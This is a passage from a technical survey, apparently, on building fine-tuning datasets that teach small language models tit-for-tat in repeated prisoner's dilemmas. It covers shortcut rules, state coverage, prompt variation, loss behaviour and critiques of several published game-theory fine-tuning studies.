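The rule "repeat my own last move" is a worse problem. It fits 26 of the 27 decisions (96%), and the only exception is in round two. A model that opens with cooperation and then follows this rule could get 96% of its training examples right but would never retaliate, even against an opponent that always defects.

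Neural networks do take this kind of shortcut. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that learn to control simulated robots by imitating an expert, and illustrates the problem with a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every time step until the light changes and then accelerates at every step. The rule "do what you just did" predicts all of the expert's actions but one, yet a car that follows it never sets off.

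Wen and colleagues expect the problem to occur when an expert's actions change rarely and the learner can work out the previous action from its input. Both conditions hold in the 27 decisions, where the history explicitly includes the player's own last move. To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each controller's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the expert in all six robot tasks, and some imitators never started moving. Imitators that relied more on their own past actions tended to earn less reward.

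Earlier work also found that giving imitators more history made them better at predicting held-out expert data but worse at the task itself. Validating on held-out 27-decision data would have the same weakness, because the shortcut works there too.

Those networks were small and learned from scratch. A language model has already been trained on text about tit-for-tat, so it might converge on the strategy sooner. No published work seems to have tested this.

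### Reaching the missing states

Different opponents lead to different states. Affonso used 13 scripted opponents for testing, and several of them would also be useful for generating data. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies. Reverse tit-for-tat defects first and then does the opposite of the other player's last move. Here is how the nine later decisions of a ten-round game divide when tit-for-tat plays each opponent, with averages for the random ones:

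| Opponent | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, or tit-for-tat | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random, cooperates 50% of the time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Random, cooperates 90% of the time | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Reverse tit-for-tat covers all four states almost evenly, but it lets the model learn a different shortcut. The game repeats every four rounds, and from round three on, "do the opposite of what I did two rounds ago" always gives the right move. A random opponent has no such pattern, but its games look unlike most real ones. An opponent that cooperates half the time cooperates in nine straight rounds only once in 512 games, so the model gets almost no training on how to respond to one defection after a long run of cooperation. A mixture of random opponents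 with different cooperation rates produces a wider range of games.

The choice of opponent also matters in reinforcement learning. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect.

**Constructed histories** require no actual games. A program writes moves for both players, either at random or to reach a chosen state, and attaches the move that tit-for-tat prescribes next. This gives direct control over what the model sees and makes it easy to include DC after an unprovoked defection, which tit-for-tat never commits in correct play. A moralgym model card describes constructed histories in which 75% of the other player's moves are cooperative, though they are for reinforcement learning.

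The drawback is that many constructed histories show "you" breaking the rule that the answer then follows. For tit-for-tat this is useful, since the model has to learn that its own past moves don't matter. With coin-flip histories, a model could also often give the tit-for-tat answer by copying the other player's most common move, which matches their last move 75% of the time over three rounds and 64% over nine. So the training set, like the test, needs some histories in which the other player's last move differs from their most common one.

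**Weighting each state equally** removes the reward for always giving the same answer, as the last column of the earlier table shows. The first round also needs its own share of the weight. But weighting can't make up for rare or missing examples. In the 27-decision set, the only CD example would have to count 18 times as much as each CC example, and a model could memorise it, while DC would still be missing. Failing to return cooperation does the most harm in self-play, so someone who cares mainly about self-play might give CC and DC a larger share. No study has compared these weightings on a repeated game.

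**Deliberate errors** keep the histories closer to real play. The program flips the tit-for-tat player's move in, say, 5% of rounds, leaves the wrong move in the history and labels the next decision correctly. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this gives about one DC decision in every two games. The wrong moves must not count as training answers, or the model will learn to make mistakes 5% of the time.

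What should happen after the error is less obvious. Against an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation in the next round. Against another tit-for-tat player, correct play after a slip is the endless alternation described earlier, so these examples train the feud in. A designer who wants the model to recover from slips in self-play should use generous tit-for-tat, with the answers after a defection drawn at random in the chosen proportion. Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, drew their training answers this way for games whose equilibrium mixes two moves. (Random answers complicate preference pairs, because neither move is always the better one.)

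The training data should above all cover the errors the trained model actually makes. Wen and colleagues describe a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then supplies the right action for the situations it reached. The expert's time is usually the obstacle, but here two lines of code can supply the right action. After a first round of training, a researcher can have the model play some games, label every decision it faced with this code, and train it again.

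Because tit-for-tat never uses the player's own moves, a training dataset could also leave them out of half the histories, a remedy that most strategies don't allow. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system by Bansal and co-authors that hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues. Leaving out the player's own moves would ruin data for win-stay, lose-shift, which needs them.

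### Labels, order, payoffs and length

The remaining features of a prompt can also become shortcuts, so a good dataset varies them. For example, Caiata and colleagues left out the name of the game, described only the payoffs, labelled the moves with random capital letters and shuffled their order in every example. They didn't train a comparison model without the shuffling, so their results don't show how much it helped.

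With two letters and two possible orders, each decision has four versions. If all four appear equally often, always choosing K or always choosing the first option does no better than chance.

Even with random letters, a model can play perfect tit-for-tat after the first round by copying the other player's last letter, without knowing which letter means cooperation. It needs the payoffs only for its opening move. Copying works with any new pair of letters but fails when the two players have different actions, such as a buyer who can pay late and a seller who can ship late. One way to prevent copying is to give the players separate labels in some examples, so that the model chooses between K and W while the other player chooses between B and H. The model then has to use the payoffs to work out which of its moves corresponds to each of the other player's. This makes the task harder, perhaps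 too hard for a very small model, and there seems to be no published test of separate labels either.

Varying the payoffs takes little work because tit-for-tat prescribes the same moves in every prisoner's dilemma. Whole-number payoffs from 1 to 10 give 160 such games in which mutual cooperation also beats taking turns defecting. The minimum continuation probability that makes cooperating with a tit-for-tat player worthwhile never exceeds 0.8 in these games. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the training answers therefore never teach a model to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player when defecting would earn a higher payoff.

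Histories should vary in length for a similar reason. In the 27-decision set, the only CD decision comes in round two, so "defect in round two if I was just exploited" would fit it as well as the general rule does. If some prompts state the total number of rounds, the set also needs final-round examples, and the designer has to decide what they should teach. Strict tit-for-tat still cooperates in the last round if the other player has just cooperated.

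The wording of the prompts should be varied too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which generates training data from utility functions, tested GPT-4o on sequential prisoner's dilemmas before and after refining the prompt. One of three choice rates fell from 95% to 2%, while the other two barely changed. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) piloted several prompts and kept the most stable one. That makes sense for an experiment on a fixed model, but in training it is better to use all the variants, since the aim is a model that plays the same way under each of them.

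### Single decisions or whole games

A training example can contain a single decision, with the game's history in the prompt, or a whole game formatted as a conversation, with each of the model's moves as a training target. *Collaboration and Conflict* supplied the history as earlier chat messages, and a model meant for that kind of use should be trained on that format.

Training on whole games takes less computing time than training on single decisions. Splitting a ten-round game into ten examples requires 45 descriptions of past rounds, because each example repeats the earlier ones, while a single conversation describes each round once. But single decisions are easier to balance, because a designer can add or remove a DC example without changing the others. They also suit constructed histories, since the model isn't trained to produce the made-up moves. For a first experiment with short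 games, I expect the extra computing time to matter little. None of the studies covered here trained the same strategy both ways.

### Bare moves or written reasons

Caiata and colleagues trained only on the answer letter. The training data could instead include a reason before the letter, such as "The other player chose W last time, so I choose W."

The clearest evidence that reasons help comes from a task unrelated to games. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions with boxed final answers. They wanted it to box its answers to every kind of question. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers to non-maths questions. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5%.

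Part of that gain had little to do with the reason. A neutral sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Rates with the other filler sentences they tried ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%. The researchers suggest that once the model has written the reason, it tends to continue in a way that fits it. If so, a model that must reply with a single letter may lose much of the benefit, because it can't write the reason first. A fair test on tit-for-tat would compare moves alone, moves with a stated rule and moves with a neutral sentence, each under both answer formats.

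The choice of who writes the reasons also affects the results. For two other behaviours, de la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite the same responses. Training on GPT-4.1's versions produced stronger behaviour but a larger drop in the model's score on GPQA, a test of general capability. In a separate experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary instructions from the start recovered most of the lost score and kept the trained behaviour, while adding them afterwards recovered the score but weakened the behaviour.

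For tit-for-tat, a program can write a correct one-line reason for every example. Alternatively, the developer can give the small model the correct move, ask it for a reason, and discard any reason that misdescribes the last round. With either method, the developer has to check the reasons as well as the moves, because a correct move that follows the reason "they betrayed me earlier" teaches something closer to grim trigger.

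### An early case: learning from a larger model

Many of these choices appear in an early experiment by Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024), in *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*. They wanted Llama-2-7b to make decisions in social dilemmas the way the much larger Llama-2-70b does. Before training, the smaller model mostly cooperated, and its decisions barely changed with the game or its setting, while the larger model's decisions changed with both.

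Lore and colleagues used four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt (where the best move is to match the other player), snowdrift (where the best move is to do the opposite) and Prisoner's Delight (where cooperating is always best). They set each game in five social contexts, making 20 scenarios: a summit between national leaders, a meeting of chief executives, industry leaders committing to environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, and friends looking for a compromise. The large model answered each scenario 300 times at a fairly high temperature and gave a motivation with each choice. They then trained the small model on these answers and motivations with LoRA.

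They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

$$\text{improvement} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\text{large}} - C_{\text{tuned}}}{C_{\text{large}} - C_{\text{small}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Each C is the number of cooperative choices in 300 runs. If the small model cooperates 240 times, the large one 150 times and the tuned one 200 times, training has closed 40 of the 90 choices separating the small model from the large one, an improvement of 44%.

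The average improvement was 46% on the 20 training scenarios, 28% with the original contexts but different payoffs, and 18% with the same games in three new contexts (sports, venture capital and room sharing). Training therefore also changed behaviour on prompts it had not used, but by much less.

Some cases did not follow the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma between competing colleagues, the large model cooperated less than the small one, but training made the small one cooperate more. In snowdrift between friends, training lowered the small model's cooperation too far, to below the large model's level.

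The measure is also unstable when the small and large models cooperate about equally often before tuning. If the small model cooperates 240 times and the large one 235, a tuned model that cooperates 245 times scores −100%, although its total has changed by only five out of 300 choices. Because the measure counts only how often a model cooperates, a general shift toward more or less cooperation can count as improvement even if the model hasn't learned to tell the games apart.

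Lore and colleagues also tested a public goods game, in which several players decide how much to give to a common pool. The large model gave 7 units in every run. The tuned model gave 5.92 on average, significantly more than it gave before training. Lore and colleagues interpret the increase as a better understanding of cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the tuned model had become more generous.

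For tit-for-tat, the main limitation is that these games included no earlier moves. The model answered each prompt independently, so the experiment can't show whether a small model learns to respond to what another player did. The training answers also came from another model, with no rule to check them against. Lore and colleagues note that the motivations may contain imprecise reasoning and probably don't reflect how the large model decides.

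The most direct follow-up is by Caiata and colleagues, who criticise the earlier study for training a single model to imitate a teacher. They trained a separate copy of each of 49 models, all with up to 3 billion parameters, on each of 15 one-shot games. Each game had 20,000 training examples, with answers taken from its Nash equilibrium. They then measured how close each copy's play was to equilibrium in the other 14 games.

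Transfer depended mostly on the pair of games, which explained 77.1% of the variation, compared with 2.8% for the choice of model. Training on the prisoner's dilemma helped a lot in two other games where the selfish move is always best, but gave no meaningful help in Harmony (also called Prisoner's Delight), where the cooperative move is always best. So transfer can fail even between games of similar structure if the best move differs. These results are weak evidence about how a reciprocal strategy would transfer, though, because the models learned to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

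### Matrix games or everyday stories

A training example in matrix form could look like this:

> You and another player repeatedly choose between option K and option W. You choose at the same time. After each round there is a 10% chance that the game ends.
>
> If you both choose W, you each get 7 points. If you both choose K, you each get 3 points. If one of you chooses K and the other chooses W, the one who chose K gets 9 points and the other gets 2.
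>
> Round 1: you chose W and the other player chose K.
> Round 2: you chose K and the other player chose K.
> Round 3: you chose K and the other player chose W.
>
> Which option do you choose in round 4? Answer with one letter.

The training answer is W. The last-round state is DC, and the history excludes most of the rival rules, because grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift, "repeat my own last move" and "copy their most common move" all give K. The layout resembles that of a prompt in *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks. That prompt also uses neutral letters, states the payoffs in sentences and lists the history round by round.

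The same decision as an everyday story:

> You and Dana take different classes and swap notes every Friday. You each prepare your notes before seeing the other's. Thorough notes take the writer an extra evening but save the reader about three evenings of study. Neither of you knows how long the arrangement will last. In the first week you sent thorough notes and Dana sent a careless page. In the second week you both sent careless pages. Last week you sent a careless page and Dana sent thorough notes. What do you send this week: (a) a careless page or (b) thorough notes?

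The answer is (b). The numbers are different, but the order of the four outcomes and the history are the same.

Stories are closer to the situations in which people might want a reciprocal model, but harder to label. If Dana was ill in the first week, many people would forgive the careless page, while tit-for-tat would not. The writer has to either leave out such details or accept that the label may conflict with the story. The writer also has to make clear what counts as cooperating. For a negotiation game, the tit-for-tat prompt in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines cooperation as being honest about one's hand and giving the coins to whoever values them more.

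Framing affects play, as *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) also notes, so the training data should include stories. The designer should hold some kinds of story out for testing. Mixing stories with matrix examples has an advantage over using stories alone, because matrix examples are easy to generate and check in large numbers.

The choice of game may matter more than the choice of format. *Pedagogical Games* reports that reinforcement learning on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings, but only when the models trained on repeated public goods games. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, the family that includes the iterated prisoner's dilemma, didn't have this effect. The models learned from moral rewards rather than demonstrated moves, but the result is still a reason not to expect two-player data alone to produce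 a broadly cooperative model.

### How many scenarios

Nobody seems to have measured how many distinct scenarios a model needs to learn a repeated-game strategy. Lore and colleagues used only one dataset size and say they don't know whether a larger or smaller one would have worked better. Their 6,000 answers came from only 20 prompts, so the fine-tuned model saw many samples of the large model's choices but few different situations. Caiata and colleagues sampled new payoffs for their 20,000 examples per game, but they didn't vary the number of examples either.

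A researcher can run a small experiment to find out how many scenarios a particular model needs. This involves training four copies of the model on 4,000 examples each, drawn from 5, 20, 80 and 320 scenarios respectively, and testing them all on the same set of unseen scenarios. If adherence to the strategy stops rising between 80 and 320, writing more scenarios probably isn't worth the effort. The number of examples is fixed because otherwise the copies with more scenarios would also get more training.

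### Checks before training

All of these checks run on an ordinary computer, and they can save a wasted training run.

- Count the examples for the first round and for each last-round state. Count DC separately for provoked and unprovoked defections.
- Run the rival rules on the data. With equal states, one-round grim trigger should get about 75% of the later decisions right and "repeat my own last move" about 50%. Include "copy their most common move" and "copy their first move". If any rival scores much higher than 75%, add histories on which it fails.
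- Recompute every answer from the finished prompt text, using a separate program from the one that generated it. This catches swapped labels and histories that list the players in the wrong order.
- Within each state, check that the right answer is equally often the first and the second option, and that each letter is right equally often. Then train a simple classifier on the letters, option order, payoffs and history length, leaving out the moves. It should do no better than chance on the later decisions.
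- Check the payoff conditions in every example, and compare any stated stopping probability with the threshold for cooperation.
- Divide training and test data by scenario, not by example. With 300 answers to each of 20 prompts, a random split would put every prompt on both sides.
- Make sure the software doesn't cut off long prompts. If it removes text from the end, the last round is the first thing to go, and the correct answer becomes a guess.
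- Read fifty examples from start to finish, including any written reasons, and work out the move by hand before looking at the answer.

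## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrated moves

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the recorded move after each game history. The training loss can be low even when the model plays the wrong strategy.

### What the loss measures

That number is the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the answer is a single letter, the only term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right move.

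Suppose the prompt describes the state CD, where tit-for-tat prescribes defection, and the untrained model defects with probability 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to −ln 0.9, or 0.11. It would reach zero only if the model defected with probability 1.

Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of examples, calculates how a tiny change in each trainable weight would affect that loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The upward push on the model's score for D is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives D. Here that difference falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.1 at the end, so an example has the most influence while the model still gets it wrong.

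A model can reach a low average loss without learning the whole rule. Suppose DC makes up 1% of the examples, and the model gives the right move a probability of 0.2 there and 0.99 everywhere else. Its average loss is 0.026, about the same as for a model that gives the right move a probability of 0.97 in every state. The loss, like adherence, should therefore be recorded separately for each last-round state.

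### When the answer includes reasoning

If the training answer gives a reason before the move, the loss also covers every token of the reason, and training software usually weights all tokens equally. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to argue for cooperation in a team game, using answers that averaged about 300 tokens and ended in a single vote. In a 300-token answer, raising the probability of the right move from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the average loss per token by only 0.005. Lowering the loss on each of the other 299 tokens by just 0.01 has twice the effect. All the tokens contribute to updates of the same weights, so at first the model mostly learns how the reasons are written.

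Short reasons written from a template cause less trouble. The model soon learns to predict the fixed wording almost perfectly, and after that most of the training signal comes from the words that depend on the history. In "The other player chose W last time, so I choose W", the model effectively chooses its move when it writes the first W, because the second only repeats it. If this model plays the wrong move, the researcher should check whether it misreported the history.

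Token accuracy, the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, can mislead in the same way. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) report in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* that a small Qwen model reached 98% token accuracy on a negotiation game. When it played the game, it wrote more than 1,000 tokens before committing to a move, and the software often couldn't find the move in the text. Their training answers were typically under 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens, so a model could predict the reasoning perfectly, get the move right only half the time, and still score 98%.

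**Loss masking** gives chosen tokens, usually the prompt, zero weight in the training loss. If the prompt isn't masked, the model also trains to predict the history, which it can't do if a program drew the moves at random. Each coin-flip move adds 0.69 to the loss however long training lasts, so the 18 moves in a nine-round history add 12.5, compared with 1.61 for the move in the example above. When a whole game forms one training example, the mask should also cover the other player's moves and any deliberate errors.

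A researcher can also mask the reasoning, so that the loss covers only the move. The model then gets no practice at writing reasons, but it will still write its own before the move when it plays. A researcher can instead keep the reasoning in the loss and give the move extra weight, for example ten times that of an ordinary token. None of the studies covered here compared these options on a repeated game.

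### Whether a model can learn to randomise

Generous tit-for-tat needs a model that forgives a defection some of the time, and the loss allows for this. Suppose a fraction q of the training answers after a defection are C and the rest are D, and the model cooperates with probability p. The average loss on these examples is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model cooperates exactly as often as the demonstrations do. With q = 1/3, the minimum loss is 0.64. A model that defects 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.54.

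A model that has learned generous tit-for-tat perfectly still has a loss of 0.64 after defections, so a lower loss on the training examples means that it has memorised individual answers. The loss is also nearly flat around its minimum, and a model that forgives 26% of defections instead of 33% has a loss only 0.013 higher. Researchers won't see this error in the loss curve, so they have to read the probability of forgiveness from the model.

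This argument covers only what the loss rewards, and a trained model may behave differently. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested how supervised fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's moves. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and four versions of tic-tac-toe in which a program can work out every best move. They built training sets that gave either one best move or all the best moves for each position, each with and without written reasoning. After training, they asked the model for eight moves in each of 200 positions per game and measured how evenly the moves were spread.

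Training on a single best move made the model more accurate but greatly reduced the variety of its moves. The version trained to reason first almost always played the same move in a given position, even when several were equally good. Much of the variety disappeared early in training, before accuracy had risen far. Sha and colleagues calculated the greatest variety a player could have at each level of accuracy, and the trained models fell well below it. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning narrows play more than better accuracy requires.

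That is true, but the single-move data trains models to do this, because each position always comes with the same answer. That makes q equal to 1 for that move, so the loss is lowest when the model always plays it. The sets with all the best moves are a fairer test of frequency matching. Models trained on them kept much more variety, though still less than the calculated maximum. Eight samples per position are also too few to show whether a model matches a particular rate, since a move with a true probability of one third fails to appear in eight tries about 4% of the time.

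Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely moves more common, barely restored the lost variety. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the measure of variety over whole games by 0.73 for the untrained model but only 0.09 for the model trained on single moves. This would be expected if the trained model were nearly certain of its moves, because a move with a probability of 99% still has a probability of 97% at a temperature of 1.3.

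Reasoning also reduced variety in the untrained model, where the drop was largest. The player that reasoned first varied its moves less in 21 of 24 comparisons across trained and untrained players. Each comparison of trained players used two separately trained versions of the model, one trained on answers with reasoning and the other on bare moves. Someone training generous tit-for-tat should therefore measure the forgiveness rate in the answer format the model will use.

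The number of passes through the data probably matters as well. Sha and colleagues used up to 18 passes. If a forgiveness dataset contains each prompt once, with one randomly drawn answer, a model that sees it 18 times can learn the individual answers instead of the forgiveness rate. The program that supplies the answers can draw new ones for each pass, so memorising them should no longer help, though no study covered here has tried this.

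### Moves calculated from a utility function

Demonstrations can come from a utility function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for a player, instead of a fixed rule. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025, revised February 2026), Wei Lu and colleagues calculated the best moves under two utility functions and used them to train two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

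The game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before answering. A strategy x has three parts: what to do when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Write U(x, b) for the points that strategy x earns on average against an opponent who behaves as b describes, when the player is equally likely to move first or second. The self-interested version maximises U(x, b). The moral version maximises

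$$(1-\kappa)\,U(x,b) + \kappa\,U(x,x)$$

The second term is what the player would earn if everyone, including the opponent, used the player's strategy. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, giving the two terms equal weight. For b they used rates from an earlier experiment with people, who cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after a cooperation and 11% after a defection.

In one of their examples, each player gets 81 points for mutual cooperation and 38 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. A self-interested player who moves first expects 47.2 points from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second, it always defects, because defecting earns 90 instead of 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first player defected. Under the moral function, the strategy "cooperate first, return cooperation,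 punish defection" scores 65.3, compared with 56.6 for the self-interested strategy. A player following the moral function therefore chooses the one-round counterpart of tit-for-tat in this game.

A program wrote each training answer, giving calculations like these as the reasoning and then the three moves. Each version of the model trained on only 400 examples, all with different payoffs. For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which the intended utility function gave a different answer from alternatives such as pure altruism.

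They tested the models on six payoff sets, 50 times each. The table gives average cooperation rates.

| Model | Moving first | After a cooperation | After a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Trained on self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the moral function | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Training on self-interest did stop the model from returning cooperation, but the model gave the same three answers in every game. It always cooperated first, although a self-interested player with the beliefs used in training should defect first in five of the six games. Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause was their selection of examples, which included many payoffs where cooperating first is best. The test format may also have contributed, because it allowed at most 20 characters, which left no room for the calculation the model had practised.

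The moral version is harder to judge because the untrained model already played almost the same way. The best evidence of learning comes from the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the only one of the six in which taking turns exploiting each other pays more than mutual cooperation. In that game, the moral function no longer favours returning cooperation. The untrained model returned it 90% of the time and the moral version 32%, which suggests that training made the model respond to the payoffs, at least in this case.

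Lu and colleagues also tried describing the two characters in a prompt. Both characters cooperated often, and their choices changed little with the payoffs. The prompt included neither the formula nor a decision procedure, so it is a weaker comparison than a prompt stating the full rule.

Each of these games ends after both players have moved, and the model has no memory of earlier games, so the training can't teach it to respond to a history of play.

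Lu and colleagues also tested the models in two other short games, where the self-interested version acted in ways that self-interest doesn't explain. It returned money to an investor 55% of the time, although keeping the money always pays more. In a bargaining game, it rejected the least generous offer every time, although rejection leaves both players with almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues also asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 if a family member would be riding in it and 87.5 if a coworker would. They see this as self-interest responding to personal stakes, but the same version rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at 0 in the family case. The moral version rated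 its willingness to buy the life-saving car at about 66 in both cases, close to the untrained model's 66 and 71.

The other application was a repeated game of 300 rounds, in which two firms set prices after seeing up to 100 rounds of history. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Pairs of moral models set the lowest prices of the three matched pairings, and they often went below the competitive price when the prompt encouraged competition. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make pricing more stable and competitive. But the moral utility function favours prices above the competitive level, because half its weight is on what a firm would earn if both charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Training changed how the models set prices, but it doesn't seem to have taught them to apply the utility function in the new game.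 The size of the change is also uncertain, because there were only three runs for each pairing and prompt.

### Tit-for-tat as part of a mixture

Arumugam and colleagues came closer to training tit-for-tat itself. They trained two small models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B, on games that included an eight-round prisoner's dilemma. They first used supervised fine-tuning on moves and short reasons written by a program. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its own points and penalized it for being exploited, colluding or harming the joint outcome.

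Each prisoner's dilemma demonstration used one strategy, drawn from a mixture of six: tit-for-tat (33%), always defect (27%), grim trigger (22%), random play (8%), generous tit-for-tat (5%) and always cooperate (5%). If the prompt doesn't reveal which strategy is playing, the model minimizes its loss by matching the average of all six. It should then cooperate in the first round 69% of the time, while tit-for-tat always does. If a player defected in the first round while the other cooperated, only always defect and random play could have produced that history, so the model should cooperate next about 6% of the time, whereas tit-for-tat would always cooperate because the other player just did.

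The measure of exploitation was how many more points per round an adversarial opponent earned than the model. Each time the model cooperates with a player that always defects, the gap over eight rounds grows by 5/8, or 0.625 points per round, so the figures for Qwen translate into numbers of cooperative moves. (The paper also lists an opponent that alternates, but the untrained model's gap of 5 points a round is possible only against one that always defects.)

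| Qwen 3.5-4B | Opponent's advantage per round | Implied cooperations in 8 rounds | Points per round with training partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.000 | 8 | 1.64 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.125 | 5 | 1.77 |
| After the reward stage | 1.250 | 2 | 2.38 |
| Perfect tit-for-tat | 0.625 | 1 | – |

After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen retaliated some of the time, but much less often than in the demonstrations. Against an opponent that always defects, a perfect imitation of the mixture would cooperate in about 1.4 of eight rounds, but the fine-tuned model cooperated in five. The reward stage reduced that number to two.

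The last column shows that the untrained model earned 1.64 points a round overall. The training partners were tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player described only as mixed. A player that always cooperates earns exactly 3 points a round with the first three, so the untrained model must have defected against partners that were willing to cooperate. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed this. The reward stage helped more, but the final model still earned less than it would have by always cooperating. The paper calls the result consistent with convergence toward reciprocal cooperation, but it doesn't give a response profile, which would show how close the model came to tit-for-tat.

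Neither stage changed Gemma much, and it earned about 2.7 points a round throughout. The paper's main table lists the opponent's advantage as 0.703 before training, 0.828 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.703 after the reward stage, but the text and an appendix give 0.625 for all three. If 0.625 is correct, Gemma already responded to an unconditional defector as tit-for-tat does, so training had nothing to improve against this opponent.

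In Arumugam and colleagues' appendix, supervised fine-tuning increased exploitation in five of ten combinations of model and game, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one, although they write that it consistently makes models easier to exploit. The prisoner's dilemma results for Qwen are among the improvements. The study includes no model trained by reward alone, so it can't show whether Qwen needed the demonstrations first.

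### Demonstrations that argue for cooperation

Qwen3-14B learned to persuade its teammates after Hsing and colleagues trained it on answers from Kimi-K2, a larger model. In the game, two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and the members of each team discuss their choice and then vote in every round. The training answers covered five scenarios, including climate policy and vaccine sharing.

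Every training answer contains a vote to cooperate. Kimi-K2 was instructed to vote this way and to keep cooperating even after being exploited, which Hsing and colleagues say was meant to prevent the model from learning tit-for-tat. A quality score then favoured games in which the team cooperated after a defection. The demonstrations therefore teach persuasive unconditional cooperation, and because the vote never changes, the model can learn it without using the history.

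Placing one trained agent among four untrained ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in stories absent from the training data. A team of five trained agents cooperated 95.6% of the time. The opponent in the main tests always defected, so a team playing tit-for-tat would have cooperated in only one round out of ten. Cooperating with this opponent doubles the team's loss for the round, from 3 points to 6, but raises the two teams' combined score.

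In one control, the trained agents could state their vote but not argue for it, and cooperation with one trained agent was only 38%. In another, Hsing and colleagues used the same settings to train a model on about 10,600 examples of general reasoning, and a full team of those agents cooperated 31% of the time. So most of the change came from the arguments in the training data, not from fine-tuning itself.

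Hsing and colleagues claim that the trained behaviour generalises, and they tested this in three ways. The mildest test used new stories with the same payoffs, and the results were uneven. In a later set of five runs, putting one trained agent in a team of five raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computing power, but only from 32% to 36% in a story about a trade war. With two trained agents, cooperation reached 88% in the computing story and 72% in the trade war story.

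They also tested the model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents gather two resources and must trade with each other to survive. All the agents had instructions to exploit others. Trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and untrained ones 21.6%. The difference is large and the setting is very different, but the comparison appears to use only one population of each kind. Agents in the same population affect one another, so the 100 agents aren't 100 independent observations.

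In the last test, a public goods game, the untrained agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 73.4 with four.

Together these tests are fairly good evidence that a cooperative tendency, and the ability to argue for it, can carry over to new settings. They are much weaker evidence about tit-for-tat, because none of them measured whether the trained model retaliates when it should. To reciprocate in a new game, an agent has to recognise when the other player defects and respond to it, which an agent that always cooperates doesn't need to do.

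The training had little effect on the model's average scores in other areas. On a set of 1,319 maths problems, the trained and untrained models' scores differed by one problem. On 164 programming problems their scores were the same, but 26 results changed, 13 from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the model behaves the same way on other tasks.

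### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that uses only supervised fine-tuning to teach a language model tit-for-tat, or any other single named repeated-game strategy, and then measures how well the model follows it. The first stage of Arumugam and colleagues' work comes closest, but its data combine six strategies.

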